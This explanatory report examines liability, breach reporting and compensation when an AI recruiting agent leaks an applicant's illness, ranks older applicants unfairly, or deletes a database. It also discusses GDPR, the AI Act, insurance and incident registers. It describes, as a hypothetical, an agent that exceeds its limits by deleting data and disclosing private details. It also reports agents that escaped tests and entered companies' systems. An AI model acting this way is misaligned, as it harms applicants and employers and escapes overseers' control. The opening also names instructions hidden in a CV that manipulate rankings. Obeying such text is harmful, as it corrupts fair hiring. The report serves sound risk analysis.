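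Some risks remain even if everyone follows the plan. The agent has to read CVs, so an instruction hidden in one could push a candidate up the ranking without the agent using any forbidden tool. A permitted message could reveal something private, and a tired recruiter could approve it. Bias against very small groups, or against people the agent never found, could go undetected.

A senior manager should decide whether these risks are acceptable and record the reasons. If the risks are unacceptable, the employer can stop using the agent to rank applicants and use it only to arrange interviews. That would remove the largest source of bias, but it would also lose most of the time savings.

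## Reporting harm and compensating those affected

If one of those remaining risks causes harm, the employer's duties depend on the type of harm. It may have three days to report the leaked details of an illness or the deleted database, but it usually doesn't have to report that its agent ranked older applicants unfairly.

### Reporting deadlines

The GDPR deadline matters most to an employer. A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to personal data being destroyed, lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The calendar invitation and the deletion can both count as breaches, even though nobody attacked the employer.

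The employer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people affected. A supplier that discovers the breach must tell the employer without undue delay. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, but the 72-hour rule applies until that becomes law.

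| Rule | What someone must report | Who reports | Deadline | Which of the three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The employer | 72 hours | The leak and the deletion |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | The agent's supplier | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | Possibly the biased ranking |
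| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The large frontier developer | 72 hours | None |

The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline can apply to an employer with ten staff, whereas New York's applies only to companies that develop the most capable models.

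### Whether anyone must report bias

No general rule in the EU, the UK or the United States requires an employer to report a biased outcome. A 2024 Colorado act, since repealed, would have required companies to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination by a high-risk system.

The AI Act could fill part of this gap in the EU. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

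- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third result can include discrimination. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. The example doesn't mention age, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits age discrimination, so it should extend to applicants over fifty. In another example, a system discards qualified candidates and the employer considers only the rest. The Commission treats this as indirect causation, so an employer could not avoid the definition by leaving the final choice to a recruiter.

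However, the draft would limit reporting to significant interference with rights "on a large scale", a limit the Act itself does not contain. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action, but gives no number. An agent that marks down 40 older applicants at one employer may fall below the threshold, while the same fault at 500 employers should exceed it. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so the supplier is the only party likely to recognise the pattern.

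Under the draft, an employer that identifies a serious incident should tell the supplier within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the supplier doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the supplier's reporting duty. But both deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of the incident. This gives suppliers a reason not to compare age groups, because a supplier that never does so may have nothing to report.

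Suppliers already subject to equivalent reporting rules in their sector have to report only the fundamental-rights category under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. For a bank's lending agent, discrimination may therefore be the main harm left to report under the Act.

### When the AI Act's reporting duty begins

Article 73 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, although the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, therefore treats the Article 73 duty as already in force for AI in certain regulated products.

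But the article that defines high-risk systems is in Chapter III, and for hiring it applies only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the supplier of a recruiting agent can hardly have a duty to report incidents in a high-risk system. The employer's duty to inform the supplier is in the same postponed chapter. The exception for unchanged agents already on the market may also cover reporting.

### Claiming for the leaked illness

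One of the six people who received the calendar invitation will probably notice the leak first. The applicant may learn of it only if that person speaks up, or if the employer decides the risk is high enough to tell her.

A person harmed by an infringement of the GDPR can claim compensation under Article 82 for financial loss or for non-material damage such as distress. They must prove that the infringement occurred and that it caused them damage. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that an infringement alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

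The closest decided case also comes from recruitment. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee used a professional network to send a message about an applicant's salary expectations to one of his former colleagues by mistake. The Court of Justice held that fear or annoyance from such a disclosure can count as damage if the applicant proves those feelings and their negative consequences. A German court had awarded him €1,000, but an appeal court overturned the award. The applicant with cancer would have a stronger claim, because health information is more sensitive and she disclosed it for a limited purpose. But for most people, €1,000 would hardly justify the cost of a lawsuit.

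The employer normally pays the compensation. The supplier is also liable if it broke its own duties as a processor or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, the applicant can claim the full amount from either, and whoever pays can recover a share from the other.

An attack does not automatically excuse the employer. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. By the same reasoning, an employer whose agent followed instructions hidden in a CV would have to show that it had taken appropriate precautions against prompt injection.

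### Claiming for the biased ranking

The older applicants are the least likely to discover what happened to them. An applicant who suspects discrimination can ask the employer for her data, and once the EU's hiring rules apply, she will also be able to ask how the agent contributed to a decision that significantly affected her. Neither request entitles her to the other candidates' results. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a complete refusal to give information can count as evidence of discrimination.

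EU law otherwise eases her burden by requiring the employer to prove that it did not discriminate once she establishes facts that suggest it did. Equality bodies may be able to help her find those facts, because the 2026 amendments let them obtain, through the market surveillance authority, records that suppliers and employers keep under the AI Act. In the United States she would usually have to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency, so an annual bias audit could easily reveal the problem too late for her to file.

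A rejected applicant's compensation depends on whether she would have got the job. Suppose an AI agent unfairly marked down 40 applicants for one post. At most one of them would have been hired, and the rest lost a fair chance at the job. For applicants who would not have been hired anyway, German law caps compensation for non-material harm at three months' pay each. In the United States, Title VII caps compensation for distress and punitive damages at a combined $300,000 per person for the largest employers, and it allows neither in disparate-impact claims. Applicants who win age discrimination claims can recover lost pay, which is doubled if the violation was wilful.

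The employer pays the compensation in most cases. US applicants may also be able to claim from the supplier if the courts ultimately accept the theory in *Mobley v. Workday* that a supplier can be liable as the employer's agent.

### Claiming for the deleted database

Recruiters will notice the deletion within hours. If they restore everything quickly, the risk to applicants is probably low enough that the employer only has to record the breach internally. If the loss is permanent, the employer will probably have to notify the data protection authority, and must also tell the applicants if the risk to them is high.

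Applicants can claim damages under the GDPR if poor security caused the loss of their data and the loss harmed them. Such claims will often be difficult because an applicant who can resend her CV has lost only a few minutes, and one who missed a deadline would have to show that the deletion was the reason.

The employer has lost the most, and its claim against the supplier depends mainly on their contract. Suppliers often cap their liability at one year's fees. If the agent costs €30,000 a year and rebuilding the database costs €200,000, the employer would have to bear €170,000 of the loss under such a cap.

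### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without requiring victims to prove fault. It covers AI systems, including those used over the internet, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Agents sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update could make an old agent count as a new product.

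A claimant can recover only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless someone uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The directive's explanatory recital 24 adds that privacy infringements, discrimination and pure financial loss "should not by themselves trigger liability". The three events therefore fare differently under the three main routes to compensation:

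| | GDPR damages | Discrimination claim | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked illness | Yes, with proof of damage | Only if the employer used the illness against her | No, unless it causes a medically recognised injury |
| Biased ranking | Only if the employer also broke data protection law | Yes | No, unless it causes a medically recognised injury |
| Deleted database | Possibly, for applicants who suffered damage | No | No, because the employer used the data professionally |

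Under the directive, someone whose personal agent deleted her family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, unless she could restore them from a backup at no cost. The recruiting agent's deletion destroys far more people's information, but the directive does not cover it because only natural persons can claim and the data served a business.

The exception for psychological injury is narrow. An applicant who developed depression after the leak would still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public could expect. A court might find that disclosing an illness is a privacy fault rather than a safety fault.

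Member states must pass their own laws to put the directive into effect. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A claimant generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian victim might have to wait for the new law.

### Dividing responsibility between developer, deployer and user

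A person harmed by an agent will usually turn to the deployer first. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision concerned a small claim about a chatbot and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that sends messages in an employer's name.

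The employer is also usually liable for what its recruiters do with the agent at work, but not always. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not vicariously liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of spite. A manager who used the agent to expose an applicant he disliked might therefore have to pay the damages himself. The employer could still be liable itself for giving him access he didn't need.

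Model developers are harder to hold liable, since they normally have no contract with the applicant and did not choose the agent's permissions. The Product Liability Directive changes this for the damage it covers. If a defective model makes the whole agent defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the agent's manufacturer or the model's manufacturer. An attacker's involvement does not reduce what either manufacturer owes the victim. An employer that builds its own agent may count as its manufacturer.

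Contracts can shift these costs between companies but cannot remove the victim's rights under the directive or the GDPR. For example, a supplier can promise to reimburse an employer for GDPR damages, but the applicant can still sue the employer. Contracts matter most for financial losses, which the directive excludes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection for people with JPMorgan's decision to make the client bear losses from an AI agent.

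An employer should therefore negotiate a higher liability cap for lost data, prompt notice of faults and access to the supplier's records before it builds a recruiting agent on a general platform. Under the 2026 amendments, the platform's supplier must give technical help to a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the supplier clearly ruled out such a change. In that case, the employer could be responsible for the agent without having the documents to defend it.

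### Why the log often decides

When several parties might be responsible for a leak, the log can show which of them caused it. If a recruiter told the agent to include the applicant's reasons for an employment gap, the user made the mistake. If the employer had given the scheduling agent access to full applications, the deployer made the leak possible. If the agent had left such details out for months and started including them after a model update, the developer may be responsible.

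Missing records can count against a defendant. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product lacks logging that safety law requires. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but may lack the evidence to do so without a log. The customer in *Moffatt* won partly because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

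Repairing the agent too quickly can destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a supplier must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation. Under the European Commission's draft, such alterations include changes to log files. The employer should stop the agent and copy its logs and settings before changing it.

Victims can also bring claims long after the event. The Product Liability Directive gives them three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, usually up to a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. Keeping the text of the log for only six months may therefore not be enough.

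### Stricter liability

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have covered claims based on fault, including some for discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after the recent incidents with AI agents in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the groups supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen are divided on the idea.

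Supporters argue that the companies that profit from agents should pay for the damage, since applicants cannot inspect an agent or refuse to deal with it. Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." This is a good argument for liability without fault when an agent injures someone, but the Product Liability Directive already provides that. It works less well for bias, because an explosion is obvious, while whether a ranking is unlawful can depend on what the job requires.

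Opponents can object that stricter rules would add to several overlapping laws and that small suppliers could not afford the risk. Uncertain liability might also discourage employers from using an agent that treats applicants more fairly than their recruiters do. These objections are strongest against automatic liability for every unequal result. They are weaker against the withdrawn directive's rules on evidence, the thing bias claimants most often lack. Those rules would have made a company explain its system without deciding in advance that it was at fault.

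### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would help victims when the supplier responsible has gone bankrupt. Insurers could also encourage precautions by charging less to employers that restrict their agents' permissions and test their backups.

The main objection to insurance is that many agents use the same few models, so one fault can cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 employers, each with a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer would pay about €10 million in an average year, and almost always between €7 million and €13 million. If every loss comes from the same faulty update, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer that based its premiums on that average could fail in the year all the claims arrived.

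Insurers also have few reliable figures on how often agents cause harm, and they cannot set premiums for bias that nobody has measured. Compulsory insurance therefore seems more practical at first for deletions and mistaken payments, where the loss is easy to see and value. The Product Liability Directive does not require insurance, but the Commission must report on its availability by December 2030.

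### A shared incident register

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that AI companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an agent breaks out of a test. In September, for example, Google announced that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares). Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's similar incident at Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

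A shared register could reveal faults that no single employer can see. Ten employers might each treat a deleted calendar as a local mistake until they learned that all ten used the same version of an agent. The European Commission plans to align reports made under the AI Act with a common format from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which would make the reports easier to combine.

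Companies can reasonably object that a public report might expose applicants' data, show attackers an unrepaired weakness or invite lawsuits. Too many trivial reports could also hide the important ones. US aviation has a partial solution. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. An AI register could do the same, as long as filing a report did not let a company withhold the underlying evidence from someone it had harmed.

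A recruiter may never know that an agent has ranked older applicants unfairly, whereas a pilot usually knows when two aircraft have come too close. A register that accepted only incidents would therefore mostly contain reports of leaks and deletions. To cover bias, it would also need the results of paired tests and outcome audits, including those that found no problem.
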